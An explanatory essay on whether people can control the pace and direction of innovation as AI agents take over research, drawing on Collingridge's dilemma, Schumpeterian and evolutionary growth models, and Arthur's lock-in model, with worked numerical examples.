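# Human control over the pace and direction of AI-automated innovation

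## What it means for people to control innovation

An innovation is a new product, process or design that someone has brought into use. Economists have studied innovation mainly as a source of growth, and most of their accounts assume that people think up the new thing, try it out, pay for it and decide whether to buy it. To control innovation, those people would also have to determine how fast technology changes and what it changes into. Whether they do is a separate question, and one much older than AI.

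Human control over innovation has become a pressing question because AI systems now do part of the work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 AI agents had reached a proposed solution to a famous open problem about fluid flow in about 88 hours. The agents tried many approaches at once and built on the promising ones. If machines can propose and test ideas at that speed, the assumption that innovation has to wait for people needs to be checked for each step of the process.

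### Invention, innovation and diffusion

An invention is the first working version of something new. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation from its first users to others. The boundaries between these stages are rough. Fagerberg (2003), in the literature guide *Innovation*, dates invention earlier, to the first occurrence of the idea, and innovation to its first commercialisation. He notes that the two are often several decades apart. Leonardo da Vinci reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an aeroplane but lacked the materials, the production skills and above all an engine, so he did not invent one if an invention has to work.

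The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, a handbook for measuring innovation, does not require an innovation to be commercial. It counts a new or improved product once its maker makes it available to users, and a new or improved process once an organisation puts it into use. This wider definition suits the question of control better because hospitals, armies and lone programmers also innovate, often without selling anything.

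Diffusion involves improving an innovation as well as copying it. Fagerberg points out that the first versions of nearly every major innovation were crude and unreliable, and he cites the economists Kline and Rosenberg for the view that later improvements may matter far more economically than the original. So nobody can settle what an innovation will be with one decision at the start, because other people will keep redesigning it.

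Pace is how much technological change happens per unit of time. It can differ from one part of the process to another. If a laboratory doubles its output of designs but customers adopt no more of them than before, the pace of innovation has not doubled.

The direction of innovation is which of the possible technologies people develop and adopt. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives the example of the car, which engineers could build around steam, electricity or combustion. It also describes how early military demand fixed the nuclear industry on a light-water reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use. The idea of direction assumes that such alternatives were real. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices hardly change, denies or plays down that assumption.

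Innovation can speed up while heading in the wrong direction. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, a population of agents improves by generating variants of itself and keeping whichever scores best. If the scoring has the wrong target, generating more variants gets the agents to that target sooner, and their measured progress still looks just as good.

### The six steps

Innovation requires people or machines to do six jobs. In a hypothetical firm that sets out to make a better battery cell, people do all six.

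| Step | What it settles | In the battery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What the work is for, and who pays | The directors want a cell that charges in fifteen minutes, and vote a budget |
| Proposing designs | Which candidates exist | Chemists suggest forty recipes for the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside the cell |
| Testing | How the candidates perform | Technicians make small cells and charge and drain them for months |
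| Choosing | Which candidate goes ahead | The head of research picks one of the three recipes that held up |
| Building | Whether the design exists in quantity | Engineers refit a production line and workers run it |
| Adopting | Whether anyone uses it | A bus maker tries the cells and places an order |

The invention is the first small cell that works. Innovation happens when the bus maker uses the cells, and diffusion happens when other vehicle makers start using them too. The order of the rows is only for convenience, since the work can return to earlier stages. As the OECD manual notes, theories of innovation have long emphasized feedback over a fixed sequence. In the battery firm, the chemists revise their recipes after a bad test result, and a complaint from the bus maker may change the goal itself.

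Human mediation means that a person has to act at one of these steps before innovation can continue. This slows the pace, since cells that finish a test on Friday evening wait until a technician returns on Monday. It also gives someone a chance to object. But the technician who loads the tester has no say over which recipe is chosen, and if she refused to load it, the firm would find someone else. Conversely, the firm could automate its testing and production line and its directors could still control both, provided they followed the results and could stop the work. Mediation gives people opportunities for control, but they may lack the knowledge or standing to use them.

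### Three conditions of control

People control a technological development when they learn of it in time, can decide what to do about it, and can change what happens through their decision. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. The directors of the battery firm might learn that the new electrolyte catches fire only after the buses are on the road. They might learn early but have already signed a loan contract that obliges them to ship. Or they might learn early and cancel the cell, only for a rival to launch a cell with the same electrolyte a month later. In that last case, they control their own firm's product but not whether such cells reach the market, so anyone who claims that people have control has to say what they control.

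The nearest precedent is research on supervising AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person supervises a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, command of her own actions, and fitting intentions. Later work on designing supervisors' jobs, such as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), uses the same four conditions. Knowledge corresponds to learning in time, command of one's actions to being able to decide, and causal power to the decision having an effect. Control does not require fitting intentions, because Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by how well supervision reduces risk, and control need not reduce risk. For example, someone who knowingly and successfully steers battery research towards a more dangerous cell is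 in control of that research.

"In time" is the hardest part to satisfy. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic explanation in 1980, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews it. While a technology is young, people could still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". As a technology ages, the first condition therefore tends to become easier to meet and the third harder. Collingridge thought that people could ease the dilemma by choosing technologies that are easy to correct and by keeping several options open so that they did not depend on any one. For the battery firm, that might mean continuing to test the runner-up recipe after the winner has gone into production, which costs money but lets the firm change course.

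Control comes in degrees because knowledge, freedom to decide and effect do. People may have more control over pace than over direction. For example, a safety regulator who can delay the new cell for a year but cannot get a safer one developed instead controls the pace of that product and very little else.

### Influence, presence and control of a single system

Influence is weaker than control, since anyone whose behaviour makes a difference to an outcome influences it, even if they don't know it. In *Democratic control* (2013), the political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people control their state only if their influence on it is effective and also pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. For example, a driver whose battery fire sets off a product recall has influenced battery design without controlling its direction.

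A person can be part of the process without having any influence over it. Sterz and colleagues rule out the observer who can only watch a risk come true, and the person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which nobody considers the supervisor's input. Taking away choice may also reduce people's knowledge. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports are weak evidence of what participants knew or could have done, but they fit Lo and Zhao's view that watching the results of automated improvement is not enough, and that people must remain able to reject a change, redirect the work and intervene.

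Much of the writing on human control of AI concerns one system at a time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate over autonomous weapons. They adopt a definition on which people can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI system and get the results they want. This is close to the three conditions above, but it applies to a single system rather than to innovation as a whole. In one of their examples, a doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, and the system has to carry out her correction. She may have complete control over how the tool affects her patient, but she has no say in which diagnostic tools companies build next or how soon they replace the current one. A legislature that banned a class of tools would have that kind of say, even if none of its members understood how any of the tools worked.

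### One person's control and a society's

Individuals can each control their own choices without society controlling the overall result. Every battery maker may choose its chemistry knowingly, freely and with full effect on its own products, yet the industry may still settle on a chemistry that most of them regret. Klinger and colleagues write that an inferior design can become dominant, and then hard to leave, through accident, short-sightedness or lack of coordination. The people who live beside the lithium mine have no part in the choice.

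A society has to learn through institutions such as the press and regulators, decide through parliaments and courts, and act through enforcement agencies. A well-known difficulty is that majority preferences can form a cycle, which makes it unclear what it would mean for a society to get what it wants. Suppose that three equal groups of voters rank lithium, sodium and hydrogen as the technology for storing a country's electricity. The first group ranks them in that order, the second prefers sodium, then hydrogen, then lithium, and the third prefers hydrogen, then lithium, then sodium. Two thirds of the voters then prefer lithium to sodium, two thirds prefer sodium to hydrogen, and two thirds prefer hydrogen to lithium, so each option would lose a majority vote against one of the others. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (2016) recalls that some commentators, most famously the political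 scientist William Riker, took results from social choice theory as grounds for abandoning the traditional idea of popular rule, and it sets out a formal theory of popular control in reply.

A modest standard avoids most of the difficulty of defining control over innovation. A society controls a development if its institutions could have found out about it in time and stopped or redirected it, and if their decision would have held. A society can meet this standard even if its voters had no single favourite among the alternatives.

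### Hard cases

Suppose the chemist who found the winning recipe publishes it. Until then she controlled whether the world had it. Afterwards she may object to what others do with it, but her objection changes nothing, so the third condition fails. She loses control because knowledge has a property the OECD manual calls non-rivalry, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The loss may take a while, because written information spreads easily but the understanding needed to use it does not, and a rival without good electrochemists could need years to catch up. Secrecy would have preserved her control. A patent can restore some of it, but only where courts enforce patents, and her control then depends on that of the courts.

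Buyers are the opposite case because they greatly affect innovation without deciding its direction. In a working market, customers choose products by price and characteristics, and so perform what the OECD describes as a selection function for innovations. When bus makers order fast-charging cells, their combined orders lead firms to develop more of those and fewer long-lasting ones. But each bus maker only chose a battery for its own buses, and most could not say what effect the orders had together. They influence the direction of battery technology without controlling it. If the same bus makers met, agreed that they wanted long-lasting cells, and bought accordingly, they would have some control, though the products on sale might change only slightly.

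A board that approves everything it is shown may or may not be in control. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of board meetings in *What do Boards Really Do?* and found that boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. But the boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, and in 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's line. Minutes also leave out the proposals that managers never brought because they expected a refusal. Whether a board is in control depends on whether it would catch and reject a dangerous cell, even if none is ever proposed, and not on how carefully it reads the papers.

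Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. If everything the board knows about the cell comes from the managers who want to build it, the managers have most of the real authority, and the board fails the first condition even though it keeps its legal powers.

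Delegation reduces control without ending it. If an owner of the battery firm never enters the laboratory and lets a manager choose the recipe, she gains from his initiative but loses some control over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole put this trade-off at the centre of their theory, and they include overload and the urgency of decisions among the factors that determine subordinates' real authority. The owner still has control if she hears about the choice before the production line is refitted, if she is free to dismiss the manager, and if dismissing him would lead to a different cell. The last condition may not hold, because a successor who faces the same investors and rivals may well pick the same recipe. On the other hand, the owner may never need to dismiss anyone, because a manager who expects her to notice will choose with her wishes in mind. He has much less reason to do so once he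 learns that she has stopped reading the reports.

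## Schumpeterian models: human effort sets the rate of innovation

Schumpeterian models are named after Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who held that capitalist economies grow mainly because new products and methods drive out old ones. In his early writing, this process depends on entrepreneurs, whom he considered a rare kind of person. The growth models that economists have built on his ideas since about 1990 replace the entrepreneur with a quantity of research labour. In both accounts, human effort limits the pace of innovation.

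### From the entrepreneur to the trained team

Schumpeter published his first theory in German in 1911, and an English translation followed in 1934. The New York Review of Books' *Joseph Schumpeter* describes its starting point as an economy stuck in a "circular flow", where people make and distribute the same goods by the same routines until entrepreneurs disturb them. *To Be or Not to Be* (Henrekson, Johansson and Karlsson, 2022) explains that entrepreneurs do this through "new combinations", which put existing resources to new and more valuable uses. Schumpeter counted five forms, some of which need no science: new products, new methods of production, new markets, new sources of supply, and new ways of organising a firm or industry.

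Schumpeter distinguished the entrepreneur from the inventor. In a battery firm, the chemist who finds a better electrolyte is the inventor. The entrepreneur is whoever sees that bus companies would pay for it, raises the money and gets the new battery into buses. Few people can do that, so on this theory the supply of entrepreneurs limits the pace of innovation, however many good electrolytes the chemists find.

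In his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter predicted that the entrepreneur would become dispensable. Introducing something new had taken a special type of person because the work lay outside familiar routine and because other people resisted it by refusing to lend, refusing to buy, or even attacking the man who tried. Schumpeter thought both obstacles were shrinking. Firms could now calculate much that once took "a flash of genius", and "teams of trained specialists who turn out what is required" were taking over technological progress. Consumers had grown used to a stream of new goods and hardly ever objected to a thing merely because it was new. He expected resistance to last only among people whose interests an innovation threatened, as with cheap mass-produced housing.

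When Schumpeter wrote that progress was becoming "depersonalized and automatized", he meant that offices and committees, not machines, were taking over the entrepreneur's role. He compared the entrepreneur to a general, who had once led from horseback but was now an office worker whom the army could often replace. People still proposed and tested designs and approved budgets, but innovation no longer depended on exceptional individuals. He expected the class that lived off enterprise to lose its function and socialism to follow. Henrekson and colleagues note that the entrepreneur has not disappeared.

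Schumpeter's point about consumers bears more directly on control. A public that accepts each new product as a matter of course has given up one of its chances to refuse. According to Schumpeter, this had already happened by 1942, when people still designed everything.

### Creative destruction as a model

Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" to describe how new products and methods make old ones obsolete. He argued that this process needs some monopoly. If rivals could copy every new product at once, nobody could recover the cost of developing it, and he found innovation "hardly conceivable" under such immediate competition.

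Economists took a long time to put this into equations. Robert Solow's growth theory of the 1950s treated technological progress as coming from outside the economy. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, firms invented new products for profit, but these products didn't displace old ones. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt added displacement in 1992. They shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who studied how sustained growth began. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, reviews the work of all three laureates and gives Aghion and Howitt's result in a simple form.

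In their model, some people make goods and others do research. Each research team has a fixed chance per year of finding a better version of the product, however long it has already searched. A team that succeeds patents its version, takes the market from the previous leader and earns a monopoly profit. Other teams then look for the next version, and the profit lasts until one of them finds it. Each version improves on the last by the same proportion, so technology grows on average at this rate:

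growth = (yearly chance per team) × (number of teams) × ln(step size)

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected number of innovations per year. The natural logarithm, ln, converts steps into growth. After k steps of 10%, productivity is 1.1^k times its starting level, so its logarithm has risen by k × ln 1.1.

Suppose that 10 teams each have a 2% chance of innovating per year and that each innovation is a 10% improvement. Together they produce 0.2 innovations a year, or one every five years on average. Since ln 1.1 is about 0.095, average growth is 0.2 × 0.095, or about 1.9% a year. Actual growth is uneven, with years of no progress between jumps of 10%. With 20 teams, average growth would be 3.8% a year.

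The number of research teams depends on the value of a patent. A simple formula for that value is the yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate of displacement. If the interest rate is 5% and 10 teams create a displacement rate of 20%, a patent is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.20), or four years' profit. With 20 teams, the displacement rate is 40% and a patent is worth only about 2.2 years' profit, because the next innovator will probably arrive sooner. Each extra team therefore makes research less rewarding for all the others, and investors stop funding new teams when the expected prize no longer covers the cost.

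The pace of innovation in the model results from investors' separate decisions about whether to fund a team, so nobody chooses it. Naudé explains why this pace may be bad for society. There can be too little research, because inventors cannot charge everyone who later copies their ideas or builds on them. There can also be too much, because part of the winner's profit is taken from the previous leader, so firms can profit from spending heavily on tiny improvements. Incumbents may even pay for patents whose only use is to block rivals.

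Aghion and co-authors later argued that firms innovate most when competition is neither weak nor very intense. If so, a government could adjust the pace of innovation through competition policy, although Naudé suspects that finding the right level of competition may be impossible in practice.

### The ideas production function

Aghion and Howitt's equation implies that a constant number of researchers will produce constant growth for ever. An ideas production function, which gives the growth of technology from research effort and the technology already known, can drop that assumption:

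growth of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that measures how productive research is. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double growth. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 2, each doubling of A cuts growth to a quarter unless L rises. With λ at 1 and β at 0, the equation has the same form as Aghion and Howitt's.

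Growth can stay constant only if the rise in L exactly offsets the rise in A. Let n be the growth rate of the number of researchers and g the growth rate of technology. Then L^λ grows at the rate λn, and A^β grows at the rate βg. The two balance when λn = βg, so in the long run

g = λn/β.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year, and if it grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.5%. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. Growth that started at 2% a year would fall to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75.

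The long-run rate does not depend on the constant θ, so making every researcher more productive does not change it. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. In the semi-endogenous model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), greater research intensity or efficiency raises the long-run level of technology and may have large effects during the transition, but it does not change long-run growth.

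Temporary changes in growth could matter a great deal to people living through them. Suppose that in the example with 4% growth in researchers, a government doubles their number overnight. Growth in technology jumps from 2% to 4%, then falls to 3% after ten years and about 2.5% after 25. Technology ends up about 41% above its old path. So people could alter the pace for decades, though not permanently, by moving labour into or out of research.

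A society could not permanently alter the rate of innovation by adding researchers because it would run out of people. It can raise the share of its population that does research, but that share must stay below 100% because some people have to do other work, such as growing food. Eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Naudé cites an estimate by Charles Jones, the economist most closely associated with these models, that if the world's population shrank by 1% a year, economic growth would fall to zero in 85 to 250 years.

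This limit depends on how much of research only people can do. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) models research as using both capital and labour. In that model, a rise in the productivity of research capital can permanently raise the growth rate, and if software replaced researchers altogether, L and the birth rate would no longer be linked.

### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

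The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who compared growth with research effort in several research-intensive areas. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), their figure for the whole economy implies that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady. Naudé cites the same work for a figure of 18 years in the United States. Research effort would have to grow by about 5.3% a year on the first figure and 3.9% on the second, both far above any plausible rate of population growth.

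Growth per researcher can fall even if ideas are no harder to find. If λ is below 1, adding researchers lowers the average output of each because they duplicate some of one another's work. But if duplication were the only cause, total growth should still have risen with the number of researchers, and Naudé describes advanced economies as having slowed since the late 1970s. So either ideas have become harder to find (β is above zero) or researchers have become less productive for some other reason.

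The economist Benjamin Jones attributes the fall in research productivity to the "burden of knowledge". Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so past success makes further success harder. Naudé also cites Klüppel and Knott, who instead attribute the fall to too much research relative to development and to worse R&D practice inside firms. If they are right, reorganising laboratories would recover some of the lost productivity. Under Jones's explanation, firms cannot reduce the amount a physicist needs to know, but they can divide that knowledge among more physicists.

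### How demand and scarcity set the direction

The equations so far contain a single technology, A, so they can describe pace but not direction. Models of directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu did most to develop, have several fields of research, and researchers choose among them based on profit. An improvement earns more if it helps to produce something expensive (the price effect) and if more people can use it (the market-size effect).

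Suppose a firm could develop a tool that lets fruit pickers do 10% more work, or one that does the same for nurses. There are a million pickers earning $20,000 a year and two million nurses earning $60,000. The tools would be worth up to $2 billion and $12 billion a year respectively, so the firm has good reason to work on nursing. Now suppose half the pickers leave the trade. The picking tool has half as many potential users, but growers compete for the workers who remain. If wages triple, the tool is worth up to $3 billion a year, and the shortage has made research on fruit picking more attractive. If growers can easily switch to other crops, wages may rise by only half. The tool is then worth up to $1.5 billion a year, and the shortage has made the research less attractive. So the scarcity of an input attracts research on it only when the input is hard to replace.

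The direction of research also depends on its past, because researchers build on existing knowledge in their field. Naudé describes how Aghion and his colleagues apply this to energy. Two centuries of improvement have given fossil fuels efficient networks, large sunk investments and powerful owners, so firms often gain more from improving them further than from developing an alternative, unless taxes or subsidies change that.

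In these models, the direction of innovation follows human demand, weighted by what each person can pay. Customers therefore influence that direction without controlling it, like the bus makers who order batteries. People who will live with the results in 2100 have no such influence, because they buy nothing today. A shortage of workers may also steer research against their interests, because high wages make it more profitable to invent machines that replace them.

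### Where people act in the models

In Aghion and Howitt's model, people propose and test designs, but the equation combines both steps into one yearly chance of success. People also build the products, and the more of them do that, the fewer are left for research. At the remaining steps, people mostly supply money. Investors set the goal by funding whatever promises a profit, and customers adopt the better version as soon as it exists. Nobody has to choose between designs, because the newest is always the best, and nobody turns down an improvement because of how it might affect other people. By contrast, Schumpeter's original entrepreneur had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing and win over people who rejected them.

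In these models, the amount of human research effort sets the pace of innovation, regardless of who chooses its direction. If machines did the research, people's limited numbers would no longer slow it down. People could still influence its direction for as long as they owned the firms and bought the products.

### Objections to the models

Naudé calls the prizewinners' work a collection of "anthropocentric stories". He objects that they credit human ingenuity with growth that depended on coal and oil, and that they assume people can always invent a substitute for whatever nature runs short of. He is not criticizing them for overlooking machines that might innovate. He finds a correlation of 0.99 between the world's energy use and its GDP per person from 1990 to 2024. He also points out that fossil fuel use has kept rising even as renewable energy has grown, which suggests that the change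 of direction has not succeeded.

If energy matters as much as Naudé thinks, both energy and the number of researchers limit the pace of innovation. A larger research workforce, human or AI, would produce more designs, but turning them into goods would still take energy.

Defenders can reply that two steadily rising series will nearly always be highly correlated, and that the correlation does not show which drives the other. They can also add energy to the equations as another input and keep the ideas production function. On substitution, Naudé quotes Aghion's view that innovation makes it possible to produce green energy and keep a good quality of life. Naudé accepts that batteries will keep improving and mainly doubts that replacements for fossil fuels will come in time and on a large enough scale. His evidence therefore weakens the hope of endless green growth more than it weakens the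 claim that research effort limits the pace of innovation.

In *Beyond Schumpeter*, Dosi (2026) objects that the growth models have lost Schumpeter's best idea, that innovation throws an economy out of balance. In the models, investors know the chance of success, the cost and the payoff, and they plan accordingly. Dosi calls this "equilibrium creative destruction" and considers it absurd, because if people could know all that in advance, the result would not be an innovation. He adds that a slump can reduce innovation for years, since firms facing weak demand do less research. He also objects that the models cannot produce a deep crisis unless people somehow find it best to go backwards technologically. He partly blames Schumpeter, who never fully gave up equilibrium as a reference point.

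Henrekson and colleagues found much the same gap when they reviewed 714 articles on Schumpeterian growth from 1990 to 2020. Only about 1% used terms such as "judgment" or "genuine uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. Only 31% mentioned an "entrepreneur", and Aghion and Howitt's 1992 article did not. Entrepreneurs are less rare in the articles than this count suggests, because half of the articles used "innovator" instead. But when the reviewers read how the articles treated innovation, they again found returns that follow a probability distribution known in advance.

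Henrekson and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could say a model of a whole economy may reasonably ignore uncertainty about single projects. An insurer, for example, can set premiums without knowing which house will burn down. Henrekson and colleagues respond that governments that want to encourage innovation, especially radical innovation, need to know what causes it.

The insurance argument works for the pace of innovation while the odds of success stay roughly the same, because the average across thousands of projects can be fairly predictable. It fails if something changes those odds, such as a new way of doing research, because past averages are then a poor guide. It is also little help with direction, because a society that wants to steer innovation has to care which innovations arrive, and an average doesn't show that.

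## Evolutionary models: people vary, choose and pass on technologies

Evolutionary models of innovation assume that nobody knows beforehand which new technology will work. People try different things, some work better than others, and firms keep and copy the better ones. Economists call these three steps variation, selection and retention. Schumpeterian growth equations reduce the whole process to a chance of success per year, which is enough to calculate an average pace. Evolutionary models track the competing variants, so they can also show how technology develops in one direction rather than another.

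Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, counts a theory as evolutionary if it explains change by partly random variation, forces that systematically weed out some variants, and inertia that preserves what survives. In his example, a house evolves if its builder starts with a tentative plan and revises the parts that turn out badly as the walls go up, but not if she carries out a finished blueprint. So one person can run an evolutionary process and remain in full control of it. Her control is less certain when there are many builders and their customers decide whose houses survive.

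### Firms that follow routines

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982) is the classic evolutionary account of how firms behave. In its models, firms act on routines, which are habits that their staff follow without much thought. Operating routines, which include the firm's technology, determine what it makes and how. Investment routines determine how much it grows or shrinks at a given level of profit, and search routines how it looks for improvements. In the book's model of economic growth, a firm searches only when its profit falls below a satisfactory level, and it is most likely to find techniques similar to the one it already uses.

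Suppose that three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make battery cells. Each can make 100,000 a year, but because their routines differ, a cell costs Alder $8, Birch $9 and Cedar $10. One round of the model then goes as follows:

1. **Production.** All three firms run at full capacity and put 300,000 cells on the market.
2. **Price.** Buyers will take that many at $9.50 each. Alder earns $1.50 per cell, Birch earns 50 cents and Cedar loses 50 cents.
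3. **Investment.** Each firm's capacity changes by 10% for every dollar of profit or loss per cell. Alder grows to 115,000 cells, Birch grows to 105,000 and Cedar shrinks to 95,000.
4. **Search.** Only Cedar is losing money, so only its engineers search. They alter their recipe slightly or copy part of a rival's, and adopt the change if tests show that it lowers the cost.

The next round starts with 315,000 cells, or more if a firm has found a way to raise its output. If the extra supply lowers the price to $9.20, Birch's margin falls from 50 cents to 20 cents, even though its staff have done nothing differently. Birch may then start searching too.

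Even if Cedar's search fails, the average cost of a cell falls from $9.00 to about $8.94, because the cheapest producer has grown and the most expensive has shrunk. Nelson reports that this kind of progress is greatest when firms' technologies differ widely in productivity. Once every firm uses the best available technique, the industry can advance only by finding a better one.

### How the model differs from optimising firms

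In Winter and Nelson's model, Cedar knows its own recipe and whatever it can learn about its rivals', and it has to try any other recipe to find out how well it works. Cedar may therefore be using the best routine its staff know when a better one exists. In a simple optimising model, it would already know every available recipe and use the cheapest.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this difference hardly matters, because if competition drives out firms that do badly, the survivors will behave as if they had calculated the best course. Nelson replies that economists learn little from this about why firms act as they do, and that it is only a start on predicting what firms will do when conditions change. He also draws on biologists who point out that survival depends on which competitors happened to be present, so a winner may be worse than alternatives that could have existed.

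Both kinds of model reproduce the main facts of long-run growth, such as rising wages and a roughly constant return on capital, so those facts don't favour either kind. The large differences in productivity and profit that persist for years between firms in the same industry are better evidence for Nelson's view, because evolutionary models predict them and standard growth models don't easily explain them. But an optimising model with copying costs or unequal managerial skill can also produce lasting differences, so this evidence mainly counts against the simplest optimising models.

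Unlike firms in Winter and Nelson's model, those in a later model by Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo can look ahead. Nelson describes them choosing between an established technology and a currently worse one that could become better, but only through use. A firm that adopts the new technology early may win the market, or it may spend money learning things that its rivals then learn from it for free. If every firm waits for another to go first, the better technology never develops, even though they all know its potential.

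### Paradigms and trajectories

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi explained why whole industries, not only single firms, search for new technologies close to what they already know. He adapted an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists usually work within an accepted theory without questioning it. Dosi's technological paradigm is a shared understanding of which problems matter and what kind of solution to look for, based on particular scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm.

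Chemists who take lithium-ion batteries for granted work on charging time, weight and cost. They may compare hundreds of electrolytes without asking whether a city could store its electricity by pumping water uphill. In Dosi's account, science limits which paradigms are possible, while economic interests and institutions, including governments, help select among them. People therefore have more influence over the direction of technology while paradigms are still competing than after engineers have settled on one.

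Engineers who agree on the problem may still not know which solution is best. Nelson describes Walter Vincenti's study of aircraft design around 1930, when planes had become fast enough that their fixed wheels caused serious drag. Designers knew of several ways to streamline the wheels and disagreed about which was best. Retractable wheels won out, but designers could learn that only through trials.

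Events in an unrelated industry can also help decide which paradigm wins. Klinger and colleagues describe how AI researchers worked with symbolic logic in the 1950s and with encoded expert knowledge in the 1980s before turning to deep learning, which finds patterns in large datasets. Many of its key ideas were decades old, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they were able to run them on graphics processors developed for video games. People who bought those processors to play games therefore unintentionally influenced the direction of AI research.

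### New technologies from old ones

Many variants are new combinations of existing technologies. An early car, for example, combined a carriage body with an engine. The economist W. Brian Arthur based his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology* on this idea. He defined a technology as an assemblage of practices and components that serves a human purpose. Each new component makes further combinations possible.

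Martin Weitzman built a growth model based on recombination in 1998. If any two of n components can be combined, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A hundred components give 4,950 pairs, and two hundred give 19,900. Possible combinations soon outnumber those people can develop, so growth in the model then depends on how much effort and money people put into turning possible ideas into usable ones.

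Suppose an industry can test 1,000 pairs of components a year. With 100 components, it can test about a fifth of all possible pairs, but with 200, only about a twentieth. Whoever decides what to test therefore has more influence on the direction of innovation as the number of possibilities grows, because people will never see how most of them would have performed.

Counting pairs exaggerates the opportunities because most combinations are useless. It also treats all pairs alike. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that people can combine technologies from related fields more easily, but that connecting unrelated fields leads to more breakthroughs. If so, an industry that abandons all but one paradigm may improve its products steadily while losing technologies it could have combined to make its next big advance.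 Recombination also describes what inventions consist of better than it describes how people arrive at them. In *The structure of invention* (2007), Arthur acknowledges that the process varies so much that it appears to have no universal features.

### How early chance can fix a direction

Arthur's (1983) model of lock-in, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concerns adoption rather than invention. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or other firms supply accessories for it. Arthur calls this increasing returns.

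Suppose that buyers of type R value A at 10 and B at 8, while buyers of type S value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone. The next buyer is equally likely to be of either type, and a buyer who finds the two equally good follows her original preference. The first six buyers might choose as follows:

| Buyer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | A's lead afterwards |
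|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | R | 11 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 3 | S | 10 | 10 | B | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth buyer would prefer B if both technologies were equally popular, but she buys A because its lead is above 2. Her purchase increases that lead, so every later buyer also chooses A. The market would have locked in to B if B had been the first to lead by 3.

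Until then, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by 1. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk that stops at either of two barriers, here 3 and −3. A's chance of winning at any lead is the average of its chances at the leads one above and one below. The chance therefore rises in equal steps, from 0 at −3 to 1 at 3:

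chance that A wins = (A's lead + 3)/6

Technology A starts with a 1/2 chance of winning, which rises to 2/3 after one sale and 5/6 after two in a row. The contest lasts nine purchases on average. So the first buyer strongly influences what everyone else will use, but she does not control it, because she is choosing only for herself and cannot know who will come next.

The winner can also be worse for everyone in the long run, even if every buyer makes the best choice for herself at the time. Suppose that each earlier adopter adds 1.5 to the value of B but still adds 1 to the value of A. One time in eight, the first three buyers will all be of type R and buy A. The next S buyer values A at 11 and B at 10, so she buys A too, and so does everyone after her. After 100 sales, an R buyer gets 110 from A, but she would get 158 from B if the first 100 buyers had chosen it.

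Reversing such a result becomes more expensive with each sale, which is the rising cost of control in Collingridge's dilemma. In the original example, once A leads by 3, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next S buyer to choose B and reopen the contest. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to be more than 98.

Chance in this model consists of "small events", which Arthur defines as events outside the observer's knowledge. He gives a timely lobbying effort as an example. Someone who knew how close the contest was could therefore steer it deliberately. The model shows that a technology's direction can become fixed without anyone having chosen it, but it does not show that nobody can ever control that direction.

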